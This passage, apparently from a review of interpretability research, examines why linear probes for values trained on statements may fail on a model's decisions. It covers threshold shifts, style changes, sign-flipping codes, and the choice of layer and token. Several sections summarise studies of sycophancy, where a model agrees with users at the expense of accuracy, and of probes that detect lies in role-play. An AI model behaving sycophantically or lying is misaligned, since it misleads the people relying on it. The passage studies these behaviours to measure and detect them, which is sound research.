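The steering direction may also favour the first or the affirmative answer, which would produce the same pattern for every value. The scenario template placed the action that expressed the value under option A, and in the test on concrete events, steering was supposed to promote the answer "Yes". Swapping the two options, or steering with the direction for an unrelated value, would show whether the direction had this effect.

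Steering had no significant effect on abstract judgements. When the models judged whether a general passage about a value was related to that value, the average probability of "related" stayed near 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are stable and hard to shift by steering. Alternatively, the passages may lie in regions of the model's representation space where a shift has no visible effect. They also observe that the models were already nearly certain about whether most passages were related.

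This certainty could explain the whole difference between abstract and concrete judgements, because Zhang and colleagues removed clear-cut cases from the concrete tests but not from the abstract one. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "related", a case that starts at 50% rises to 73%. But if half the cases start at 99% and the other half at 1%, the same steering raises the average only from 50% to about 51%. The same internal effect would therefore look large in the concrete tests and nearly absent in the abstract one. Comparing the changes in log-odds, or applying the same filter to both tests, would remove this problem.

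### A direction for approval

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a direction that seems to transfer much further. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and told it to answer A for support or B for opposition. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most. At layer 28, a statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

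Steering along the axis also changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative. Lu and colleagues then derived separate axes from two other tasks, in which the model judged whether words were positive or negative and whether claims about alphabetical order were right or wrong. They projected the activations from each task onto that task's own axis and onto the judgement axis. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabetical claims. They conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true on a shared dimension.

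Those two correlations overstate how closely the axes align. Compared entry by entry, the judgement axis correlated at 0.556 with the axis for words and 0.640 with the axis for the alphabet. The activations' positions along two axes can correlate much more strongly than the axes themselves, because the activations for "right" and "wrong" form two groups that many different directions separate. Suppose the groups lie 10 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint along one axis and 6.4 along another. Even if the variation within each group is unrelated between the axes, the positions correlate at 0.98. A correlation of 0.640 between the axes is still far higher than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they are partly aligned.

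Part of what the tasks share could be the format of the answer. In all of them, the model gives a short verdict, and Lu and colleagues recorded the activations just before it. In the alphabet task, an activation's position on the axis predicted the model's own answer better than the correct answer in seven of eight models. Gemma-2-9B was right only 51% of the time, but the axis predicted its answers with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.706 for the correct ones.

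Lu and colleagues controlled for format in several ways. For the headlines, the model answered M or N instead of A or B, which rules out a simple preference for the letter A. Both prompts introduced the favourable answer first, so changing the letters does not rule out a preference for the first option. But steering also affected ratings from 0 to 9, where high numbers meant approval. When the model chose between two words in varying order, steering affected pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" but not pairs like "apple" and "banana". It also shifted which side the model took in written arguments about controversial claims. A preference for particular letters or option positions cannot explain all of these results.

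A general tendency to approve could explain them. Lu and colleagues propose something close to this, a direction they call the "valence-assent axis", and expect it to matter little in tasks that call for no verdict, such as adding two numbers. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe may measure something similar. They trained it only on choices between tasks, but on Gemma-3-27B it also separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations.

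A fairness probe could transfer to decisions without detecting fairness. If endorsing fairness always means agreeing with a statement in the training set, the probe may learn to detect agreement. It might then predict the model's decision when the prompt is "Should the team share the bonus equally?" but fail when the same decision is presented as a choice between two splits. Researchers can avoid this by wording half of the statements against fairness, so that endorsing fairness sometimes means disagreeing. They can also test the probe on decisions about an unrelated value, such as courage. If it predicts those equally well, it is probably detecting approval in general.

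## Whether the probe's direction failed or only its threshold

A probe can detect the right value and still score at chance on decisions, because its threshold can fail even when its direction works. The direction ranks the decisions, and the threshold divides them into yes and no. If the direction still ranks fair decisions above unfair ones, the probe has found something that statements and decisions share, and its low accuracy does not support the separate-mechanisms view.

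### A shift in every score

Suppose a fairness probe gives statements that endorse fairness an average score of +2 and dismissive ones an average of −2. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The probe is then right about 98% of the time. On decisions, every score drops by 5, so fair choices average −3 and unfair ones −7. The probe now labels nearly all the decisions unfair, and if half of them are fair, its accuracy is about 50%.

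The AUC is unchanged because the order of the scores is unchanged. The averages are still 4 standard deviations apart, so the formula from the earlier example of partial overlap gives an AUC of Φ(4 / √2) ≈ 0.998. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte prove this formula in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026).

Moving the threshold to −5 restores the accuracy of 98%.

Such a shift can be unrelated to fairness. If switching from statements to decisions adds the same vector δ to every activation, every score changes by w·δ. Suppose w has length 1 and δ has length 50, because decision prompts are longer and formatted differently. A cosine of only −0.1 between w and δ would lower every score by 5.

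A change in the size of the activations can do the same. Suppose w·h averages 22 for fair cases and 18 for unfair ones, and b is −20, so the average scores are +2 and −2. If the activations shrink by 20%, the averages of w·h fall to 17.6 and 14.4, but b stays at −20. The average scores become −2.4 and −5.6, so most cases of both kinds fall below the threshold.

A quick check is to count how many decisions the probe labels fair and how many it labels unfair. If the bonus probe, which is 52% accurate, labels nearly every decision unfair, its threshold is a likely cause of the failure. If it labels about half of them fair, and about half of them are fair, a new threshold probably won't help much.

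### Moral foundations in sentences and stories

Reblitz-Richardson found a pattern like this with the probes for the six moral categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which psychologists use to trace moral judgement to concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The probes were trained on pairs of short declarative sentences. A companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), gives the example "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

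The probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of this kind. Reblitz-Richardson then applied them to 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written as brief narratives. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of pain. Each dilemma had a matched neutral text.

To score the probes as classifiers, Reblitz-Richardson used Youden's J:

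J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Sensitivity is the share of moral texts that the probe labels moral, and specificity is the share of neutral texts that it labels neutral. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that labels moral and neutral texts moral equally often. In the example with the shifted scores, J falls from 0.95 to about 0.001. When the two kinds of text are equally common, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so a J of 0.2 means 60% accuracy.

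The care and fairness probes transferred well to the dilemmas, but J was below 0.2 for the authority and loyalty probes. Transfer was 61.3% for OLMo-2 1B and only 54.0% for the larger OLMo-2 7B.

Reblitz-Richardson then ignored the thresholds and checked whether each moral text scored higher than its neutral partner. The moral text scored higher in more than 95% of pairs for every foundation. Directions built from differences between average activations did slightly worse, at about 91% for authority.

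Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions transfer but the thresholds do not, and attributes the shift to register, the style of a text. The narratives did produce smaller activations than the declarative sentences, and this can leave a threshold in the wrong place, as the example with the 20% reduction shows.

### What matched pairs can hide

A probe can more easily rank a moral text above its own neutral partner than above a randomly chosen neutral text, and AUC measures the latter. Suppose each moral text scores 2.33 points higher than its partner on average, and each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The moral text then scores higher in 95% of pairs. But a story set in a hospital may score higher than one set at a family dinner, whatever its moral content, and this affects both texts in a pair equally. If these topic differences have a standard deviation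 of 5, the AUC over all the texts is only 0.63. The best single threshold gives an accuracy of 59%, or a J of 0.18.

The results for authority and loyalty have two possible explanations. All the scores may have shifted together, in which case a new threshold would fix the probe, or they may vary so much between topics that no single threshold would work. Reblitz-Richardson reports neither an AUC over all the dilemma texts nor the accuracy with a reset threshold, either of which would help decide between the two explanations. Under both, the direction still carries information about moral content, so the low J is not evidence that the model encodes morality separately in sentences and stories.

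It is less clear how specific that information is. The six directions have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for the directions of six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, that Reblitz-Richardson probed in the same way. So a loyalty probe might rank the dilemmas correctly by detecting moral content in general. It might even detect emotional content, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for this.

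The evidence is also limited, because each probe was trained on only 32 pairs and all the models were base models from one family, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and that training may change how a model makes decisions.

Most importantly for comparing stated and enacted values, the models never made a choice. The dilemmas describe what a character did, and a text about breaking protocol to relieve pain involves both care and authority, whichever of the two the model would favour. The matched pairs show that the probes detect moral content, but they don't show that this content guides a model's choices.

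Reblitz-Richardson steered OLMo-2 7B along the foundation directions, and the effects grew with steering strength. But the study did not compare them with the effects of random directions, and the largest effects came at strengths that pushed activations outside their normal range. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that steering along foundation vectors predictably changed models' behaviour. This result is closer to the evidence needed, although it does not test whether these particular probes track choices.

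### Changing only the style

The dilemmas differ from the training sentences in both content and style, so they cannot show that style caused the shift. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated style from content, using medical facts instead of values. They took 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each question-answer pair in four styles. They trained probes to detect correct answers in the textbook style, then tested them on unseen questions in all four styles.

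Changing the style lowered the AUC by about 0.10 on average across four models, from 0.775. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The probe outputs a probability that the answer is correct, and the best cut-off is the one that maximises J on the test set.

| Style | AUC | Best cut-off | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | Accuracy at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
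| Patient's own words | 0.730 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

The best threshold ranges from 0.04 to 1.00 even though the medical content is the same, so style alone can change it. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but not their ranking.

However, the threshold explains only a small part of the lost accuracy. Resetting it gains 3 to 5.5 percentage points in the three new styles, and this estimate is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same examples they used to measure accuracy. With the best threshold for each style, accuracy is still 8.5 to 11.5 points lower than for textbook prose. The changes in threshold also look larger than they are, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Style can therefore damage both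 the ranking and the threshold, so a researcher who finds a displaced threshold should still check how much accuracy moving it restores.

### Separating the two failures

The simplest remedy is to report AUC beside accuracy. A high AUC with an accuracy near 50% suggests that the threshold failed rather than the direction. But the AUC should be compared with that of random directions, which can also score well on some sets of examples, as in Yen's experiment on conflicts between text and memory. Yen also warns that a stable AUC doesn't prove there is a signal. The transferred probe's AUC barely changed when the model regenerated its answers, but the AUC of any fixed direction would be just as stable, whether or not the direction was meaningful.

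Researchers can also reset the threshold with a few labelled decisions. In the example with the shifted scores, they could take five fair and five unfair decisions and put the threshold halfway between the two average scores. This threshold would typically miss the ideal position by about 0.3, which lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. They would then measure accuracy on other decisions. Resetting the threshold changes one number and doesn't change w, so any success still depends on the direction learned from statements.

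Centring removes any constant offset between the statements and the decisions, and it needs no labels. The researcher subtracts the statements' average activation from each statement's activation, and the decisions' average activation from each decision's.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, show how much this can matter. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and distinguished three motives: warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. They trained a probe to identify the motive when a system prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a matching personality, then tested it on 60 scenarios with no such prompt, where the situation supplied the motive. At layer 22, the probe was right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After they standardised the activations in each context separately, its accuracy rose to 82%.

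The offset may not account for the whole gain. Standardising also divides each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, which changes how much each entry counts and can improve the ranking. Layer 22 was the best of the six layers tested, and the other five reached only 45% to 65% after the same correction.

Centring works best when both contexts contain the same mix of cases, as they did in that study. Suppose 80% of the bonus decisions are fair, and fair decisions still score about −3 and unfair ones about −7. Centring then puts the threshold at the average score of −3.8 instead of at −5, and accuracy is 83% instead of 98%. Centring can also erase a real difference. A model that endorses fairness in half of its statements but rarely acts on it should have a lower average score on its decisions, and only labelled decisions can show whether a drop has this cause.

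Another approach is to vary the style of the training statements independently of the value. Mishra and colleagues trained a second probe on a mixture of all four styles, with the same number of facts. Its AUC was 0.06 higher on average on the three non-textbook styles and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. For a value probe, the statements could include stories, dialogues and lists of options, with as many endorsements as rejections in each format so that the probe can't use the format to predict the label.

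### When the ranking fails too

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a direction that no longer ranks decisions correctly. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that, once each context is centred, a probe transfers only to the extent that the two contexts' directions align. If the directions are perpendicular, the probe does not separate the target cases at all, and if they are opposite, it ranks the cases backwards.

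*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measures this loss by dividing the transferred probe's separation by that of a probe trained in the target context. As in the example of partial overlap, this share equals the cosine between the two directions if both groups have the same spread in every direction. The table applies this measure to the fairness example. In each case, a probe trained directly on the decisions would be right 98% of the time.

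| What goes wrong on decisions | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score drops by 5 | 50% | 98% | 0.998 |
| The probe has a cosine of 0.25 with the right direction | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |
| The probe reads a cue that decisions lack | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last case is the hardest to distinguish from separate mechanisms. For example, a probe that has learned to detect warmth instead of fairness will score fair and unfair decisions alike if they are all written in the same flat tone.

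*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives a formula for intermediate cases. If a fraction α of the texts carry the cue, and the cue separates the two groups by s standard deviations, then

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

The three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text carries the cue. With s = 4, the AUC is 0.998 if every text carries the cue, 0.84 if half do, 0.58 if a tenth do and 0.5 if none do.

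Mishra and colleagues may have found a cue of this kind. When they moved their probes to MedMCQA, a different set of medical exam questions, the AUC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the original exam's format barely changed the AUC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). By elimination, they suspect that the drop occurred because the two exams' writers construct wrong answers differently. The probes may have partly learned what wrong answers look like in one exam, though the researchers did not test this directly.

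Even when a probe ranks examples poorly in a new context, another direction may work in both contexts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds, such as logical and fictional ones. The probes transferred well between these kinds but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues argue that a probe trained in one context can miss a general direction because it mixes general features with features specific to that context.

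However, a jointly trained probe can succeed even if the model has no single encoding of honesty. If a model had one direction for honesty about facts and a perpendicular one for honesty under social pressure, a probe could add the two together and work in both contexts. Steering along the general direction also slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along the more specific ones improved them, so the model may not use the general direction to produce its answers.

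Earlier work inferred from the limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and lying that the two have distinct mechanisms. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) challenges this inference, arguing that the same components can write in different directions for different tasks. The components studied were attention heads, which move information between tokens. In twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads that mattered most for one behaviour also mattered most for the other. When models agreed with opinions that have no correct answer, many of the same heads were active but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. A probe can therefore fail to rank cases in a new context even though the model uses many of the same components there.

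In the bonus example, a researcher could test whether the probe relied on a cue found only in the statements by rewriting them so that endorsements and dismissals are equally warm, then retraining the probe. If the new probe ranks the decisions correctly, the original failed because it relied on warmth. If the new probe still fails while a probe trained on decisions succeeds, it becomes more plausible that the model encodes the value differently in statements and decisions. If the probe trained on decisions also fails, the model may encode the value non-linearly or at another layer or token.

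## Whether the value is encoded in a form or place the probe cannot read

A probe that reads one linear direction at one position can also fail because the model encodes the value non-linearly, across several directions, or at a layer or token the researcher did not read. In each case, the model may still use the same representation for its stated values and its decisions, and a researcher can look for evidence of each kind of encoding.

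### A code that changes sign

Suppose one entry of the activation stores the product v·c. The value v is +1 if the model favours the fair option and −1 if it does not. The context c is +1 for statements and −1 for decisions. This could happen if the statements ask what the model would endorse, the decision prompts ask which option it would reject, and the entry tracks the answer it is about to give.

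| Context | Favours the fair option? | Entry v·c | Output of a probe trained on statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (c = +1) | yes (v = +1) | +1 | "fair", correct |
| Statement (c = +1) | no (v = −1) | −1 | "unfair", correct |
| Decision (c = −1) | yes (v = +1) | −1 | "unfair", wrong |
| Decision (c = −1) | no (v = −1) | +1 | "fair", wrong |

If a probe is right about every statement and wrong about every decision, its AUC falls from 1 on the statements to 0 on the decisions. Unrelated encodings would give an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC of 0 means the probe's output still separates the decisions perfectly, and the researcher only has to reverse it. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign that the encodings of statements and decisions share structure. A researcher who checks only whether the probe beats chance would miss this.

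If the researcher pools both contexts, this entry equals +1 and −1 equally often for each value of v, so a linear probe on it scores at chance. As in the earlier example with h₁ and h₂, giving the probe c as a second input helps only if the probe can multiply its inputs, because (v·c)·c = v.

The bonus probe's 52% accuracy could be the average of a success on some prompts and an inversion on others. If half the prompts ask which split to choose and half ask which to reject, the probe might be right about nearly all of the first half and wrong about nearly all of the second. Computing accuracy separately for each wording and each order of the options would show whether this happened.

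A model may also store v and v·c side by side. A probe trained only on statements cannot distinguish them, because c = +1 there and the two are equal. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), both kinds of feature were linearly readable, but reading the product took weights about 2.4 times as large. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the probe would tend to find v, which transfers correctly to decisions.

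Inversion can also come from the wording of the examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well a classifier given only the text transfers between sets of true and false statements. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0% on statements that one number is smaller than another, presumably because it had learned that a high first number makes a sentence true. A published truth probe for Llama-2-13B scored 7% on the same transfer, so its inversion is not evidence of a shared representation of truth. Researchers should run the same comparison with a text-only classifier before interpreting an inverted value probe.

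### Othello and the wrong label

The Othello model mentioned earlier is the best-known case of an apparently non-linear encoding. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being shown the board or given the rules. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the model tracked the board anyway.

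The linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the best linear probe's 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed only the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), classifying each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty instead of by colour. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With colour labels, linear probes had reached 75.0% and non-linear probes 98.7%.

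The relabelling works because colour is a product like v·c. The current player's pieces are black when black is to move and white when white is to move, so over a whole game the same activation corresponds to "black" about half the time and "white" the other half. Linear colour probes reached 75%, which is about what a probe would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest. Roughly 53% of squares are empty, and guessing half of the remaining 47% correctly brings the total to 76.5%.

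Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They edited its activations to change the owner of a piece, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

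The linear probes on Othello-GPT failed because they were trained to predict the wrong label. A common test, which *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies to grammar, compares linear and non-linear probes for the same property to infer whether the model encodes it linearly. On Othello-GPT, that test would have indicated a non-linear encoding. A better result from the non-linear probe shows that the researcher's label is not a linear function of the activations, but a closely related label may be.

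A value probe could have the same problem. A researcher might label the bonus decisions by whether the model divides the money evenly, while the model encodes whether a split favours the person it is working for. If the manager makes the request in some prompts and the friend in others, the relation between the researcher's label and what the model encodes changes from prompt to prompt.

Linear probes can fail to read some encodings even with the correct label. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear output network in place of the usual linear layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe for the same answers reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too.

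Saurez and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers are different because components such as the output layer read activations linearly. They prove that any feature read this way occupies the same subspace in every context. But the theorem assumes that the feature is linearly readable, so it cannot show that fairness is linearly readable.

### Truth and the word "not"

Research on how language models represent truth provides a natural example of an encoding that needs more than one direction. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth only in the training data.

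Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a different explanation. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction t_G, whether they are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, which carries the product τp, true statements score higher if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. At layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

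When every training statement is affirmative, p is always +1 and the two directions cannot be told apart. A probe based on the difference between average activations learns their sum, t_G + t_P. How well it then separates negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe transfers if t_G is longer than t_P and inverts if it is shorter. If they are equally long, the probe scores at chance, even though there is a direction that works for both kinds of statement.

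Later work suggests that the balance shifts as the model processes a sentence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But their AUC on negated statements was about 0 between layers 4 and 10, and it rose only in the middle layers.

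The formula fits this pattern. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G only about 10%, so the formula predicts that the probe will invert. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

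Other studies also suggest that the number of dimensions may not be fixed. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B separated true from false statements about facts the model had learned, and that adding dimensions did not improve the separation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the kind of probe, though it counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer.

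A probe's failure on multi-step problems is harder to explain by adding a second direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on claims about five cities. Its AUC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. They note that the model could encode truth non-linearly or spread it over parts of the network they did not probe.

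### How far the analogy with truth goes

Negation changes the truth of a sentence in a known way, so researchers know which variable to add. They know of no comparable change when a model goes from stating a value to making a decision. Fairness is also harder to label clearly than a fact about Paris, and the models in these experiments only read statements and made no decisions.

In the closest parallel, Poulis and colleagues kept the sentences the same but changed the task. In one condition the model only read a sentence, and in the other the prompt first asked whether the sentence was correct. For simple facts, the two conditions produced nearly perpendicular truth directions. Probes trained on the first condition performed much worse on the second at some layers. Judging whether a sentence is correct is very different from making a choice with consequences, but the result shows that changing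 the task alone can change the direction a probe finds.

It is also too easy to fit a two-dimensional account to values. Let d_S be the difference between the average activations of fair and unfair statements, and d_D the same difference for decisions. A researcher can always define

t_G = (d_S + d_D)/2 and t_P = (d_S − d_D)/2,

so that d_S = t_G + t_P and d_D = t_G − t_P. This works even if the model encodes fairness in statements and in decisions along two unrelated directions. In that case d_S and d_D are perpendicular, t_G and t_P are equally long, and the transferred probe scores at chance. As with the jointly trained honesty probe, a direction that works in both contexts does not establish a shared representation.

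The evidence for the general truth direction is that it worked on material outside its training set. It separated true from false statements on new topics, in German and in sentences joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues also used it to distinguish 49 lies from 55 truthful replies in role-playing scenarios with about 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A fairness probe trained jointly on statements and bonus decisions should meet the same standard by also predicting decisions of another kind, such as how to share out a tedious task.

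Experiments on preferences give more direct evidence that several directions matter. Gilg and colleagues removed their probe's direction from Gemma-3-27B's recorded activations and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probe predicted choices between similar tasks almost as well, but failed on topics absent from its training. When the model adopted other personas, however, the second probe's direction tracked their preferences about as well as the original, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. A third direction worked for some personas but mostly failed for those whose prompts reversed the model's usual preferences.

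The angle between two probes is a poor way to count such directions. Gilg and colleagues' probes for different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet a probe trained on one persona predicted the preferences of others moderately well. Activations are correlated along many directions, so two probes with quite different weights can produce similar scores.

### Choosing the layer

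Researchers often pick the probe's layer in the source context and reuse it in the target, as Zhang and colleagues did. They typically used layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. They acknowledge that single-layer probes have limited accuracy because the signals are distributed. Their probes also read only what one component of the layer adds to the running activation, so they could miss a value that an earlier layer wrote and later layers only carried forward.

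The negation results show how this procedure can go wrong. A researcher who looked only at affirmative statements might choose layer 4, where the probe was already nearly perfect, and then find that its predictions were inverted on negated statements. A probe at a middle layer would have scored no better on the affirmative statements but would have transferred to the negated ones.

A probe's accuracy in the context it was trained on is often little help in choosing a layer. Sadeghi and Becker found that for truthfulness and sentiment, a probe's AUC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the way through the model onwards. This counts against blaming every failure on the choice of layer, at least in the original context. But similar AUCs across layers do not show at which layer the probe will transfer.

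The best layer to probe may also differ between contexts because some judgements take more processing. Poulis and colleagues could read whether simple facts were true from early to middle layers, but could read whether arithmetic was correct only from much later ones. If a model recognises a fair statement by layer 12 but has to compare two ways of splitting a bonus before it can assess a decision about one, a probe at layer 12 would read the decision too early. Researchers can test for this by applying a probe trained on one layer to activations from others.

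Gilg and colleagues tested preference probes on activations from layers other than the ones they were trained on. Probes from about layer 26 onwards worked on one another's activations, but probes from early layers did poorly on late activations, and vice versa. Average transfer between personas stayed at about 0.44 between layers 25 and 53, so the choice of layer within that range made little difference.

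A preference may be easiest to read at one layer, while changing it has the most effect at another. In the same study, steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, but probes generalised best at layer 32. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar mismatch in three multimodal models. The best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, and the best layer for steering from 48% to 74%.

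*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, probes for five families of concepts exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer tested, yet steering at the layer with the best probe had almost no effect. The paper attributes the probes' accuracy to the activations' 2,304 dimensions, which let a classifier separate almost any two groups. The effect of steering depended instead on how well the concept aligned with the model's output layer.

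A late layer may hold information that the model computed after its answer. In the second half of Othello games, Nanda and colleagues could often read the legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's representation of the board in those games changed its predicted moves, so the model was still using the board, but it may also have had a way to find legal moves without the complete board.

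### Choosing the token

The choice of token to probe matters for the same reasons. Gilg and colleagues compared probes at three tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. On Gemma-3-27B, the three probes' correlations with the model's preferences differed by less than 0.01, but averaging activations over the words of the task gave visibly worse results.

They also tested how the marker at the end of the user's message affects a choice. They gave the model the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied its activation at this marker into the original run. Copying it at every layer flipped 57% of the choices. Copying it at a single layer flipped more than half of the choices between layers 28 and 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 onward.

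The steering experiments acted on the task tokens at earlier layers. Together, the results suggest that the model evaluates each task at that task's tokens, then combines the evaluations into a choice at the end of the message. A probe that reads the end of the message at layer 20 might therefore find little, even if tokens elsewhere in the prompt already encode which option the model prefers.

Testing the probe at every layer and token makes it less likely to miss where the value is encoded, but also makes a high score by chance more likely. If a researcher with 30 fair and 30 unfair decisions tried 32 layers and 5 tokens, and the 160 results were independent, the best AUC would reach about 0.70 by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the best chance AUC would actually be lower. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the layer and token on one set of decisions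 and measuring the AUC on another. A real signal should also appear across neighbouring layers.

### The last step before the answer

There is one place where a linear probe for a choice cannot fail. After the last layer, the model normalises its activation to a vector z and computes a score for each possible next token from the dot product of z with that token's output vector u. For a choice between the answers A and B,

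score(A) − score(B) = (u_A − u_B)·z.

The model prefers A exactly when this difference is positive. A linear probe with the direction u_A − u_B and a threshold of zero therefore identifies the preferred answer every time, without any training. This holds for one-token answers when the probe reads the position just before the answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, a probe at the end of the prompt may read the activations too early.

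Lee and colleagues point out that the main theoretical results on linear concepts cover only the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Why the structure is clearest there is still an open problem.

The guarantee also covers only the letter the model picks, not the value. Researchers normally vary the order of the options, so the even split is option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half. The model then picks the even split only when its letter matches the one assigned to that option, and a linear probe may be at chance on whether they match, even at the last step.

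Gilg and colleagues found signs of such a positional code. When they copied the marker's activation into a prompt with two unrelated tasks, it still flipped about 31% of choices, compared with about 84% when the prompt had the same tasks as the original. So part of the activation encoded "pick the second option", regardless of what that option was. Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing each order of the options separately, or by scoring the words of each option and comparing the two scores.

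Since the letter is always readable at the end, a successful probe there is not evidence about fairness. A researcher can test whether the direction learned from statements, w, influences the final scores by moving the activation a small step along w at an earlier layer and measuring the change in score(A) − score(B). If w affects the decision by representing fairness, the difference should rise when A is the even split and fall when B is. If it rises in both cases, w favours the letter A. If it hardly changes, the test gives no evidence at this layer and token that the decision depends on w.

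### Whether the shared-representation hypothesis can still fail

A critic may object that these possibilities make the hypothesis of a shared representation impossible to refute, because its defenders can respond to any failed probe by suggesting a more complicated code, another dimension or a different layer. Lee and colleagues raise the same problem for the claim that models represent some features linearly, since defenders of that claim can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it was never meant to cover.

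The reply is that each suggestion predicts something that a researcher can check.

| Suggested reason for the failure | What a researcher should find if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The code is non-linear | A probe that can combine entries predicts new kinds of decisions better than a linear probe does | It does no better, although it can recover a product planted in artificial data |
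| The code uses several directions | A linear probe trained on statements and some decisions also predicts other kinds of decisions | It works only on the kinds of decisions it was trained on |
| The code is at another layer or token | A sweep finds transfer at neighbouring positions, and it holds up on fresh decisions | Only isolated positions succeed, and they fail on fresh decisions |

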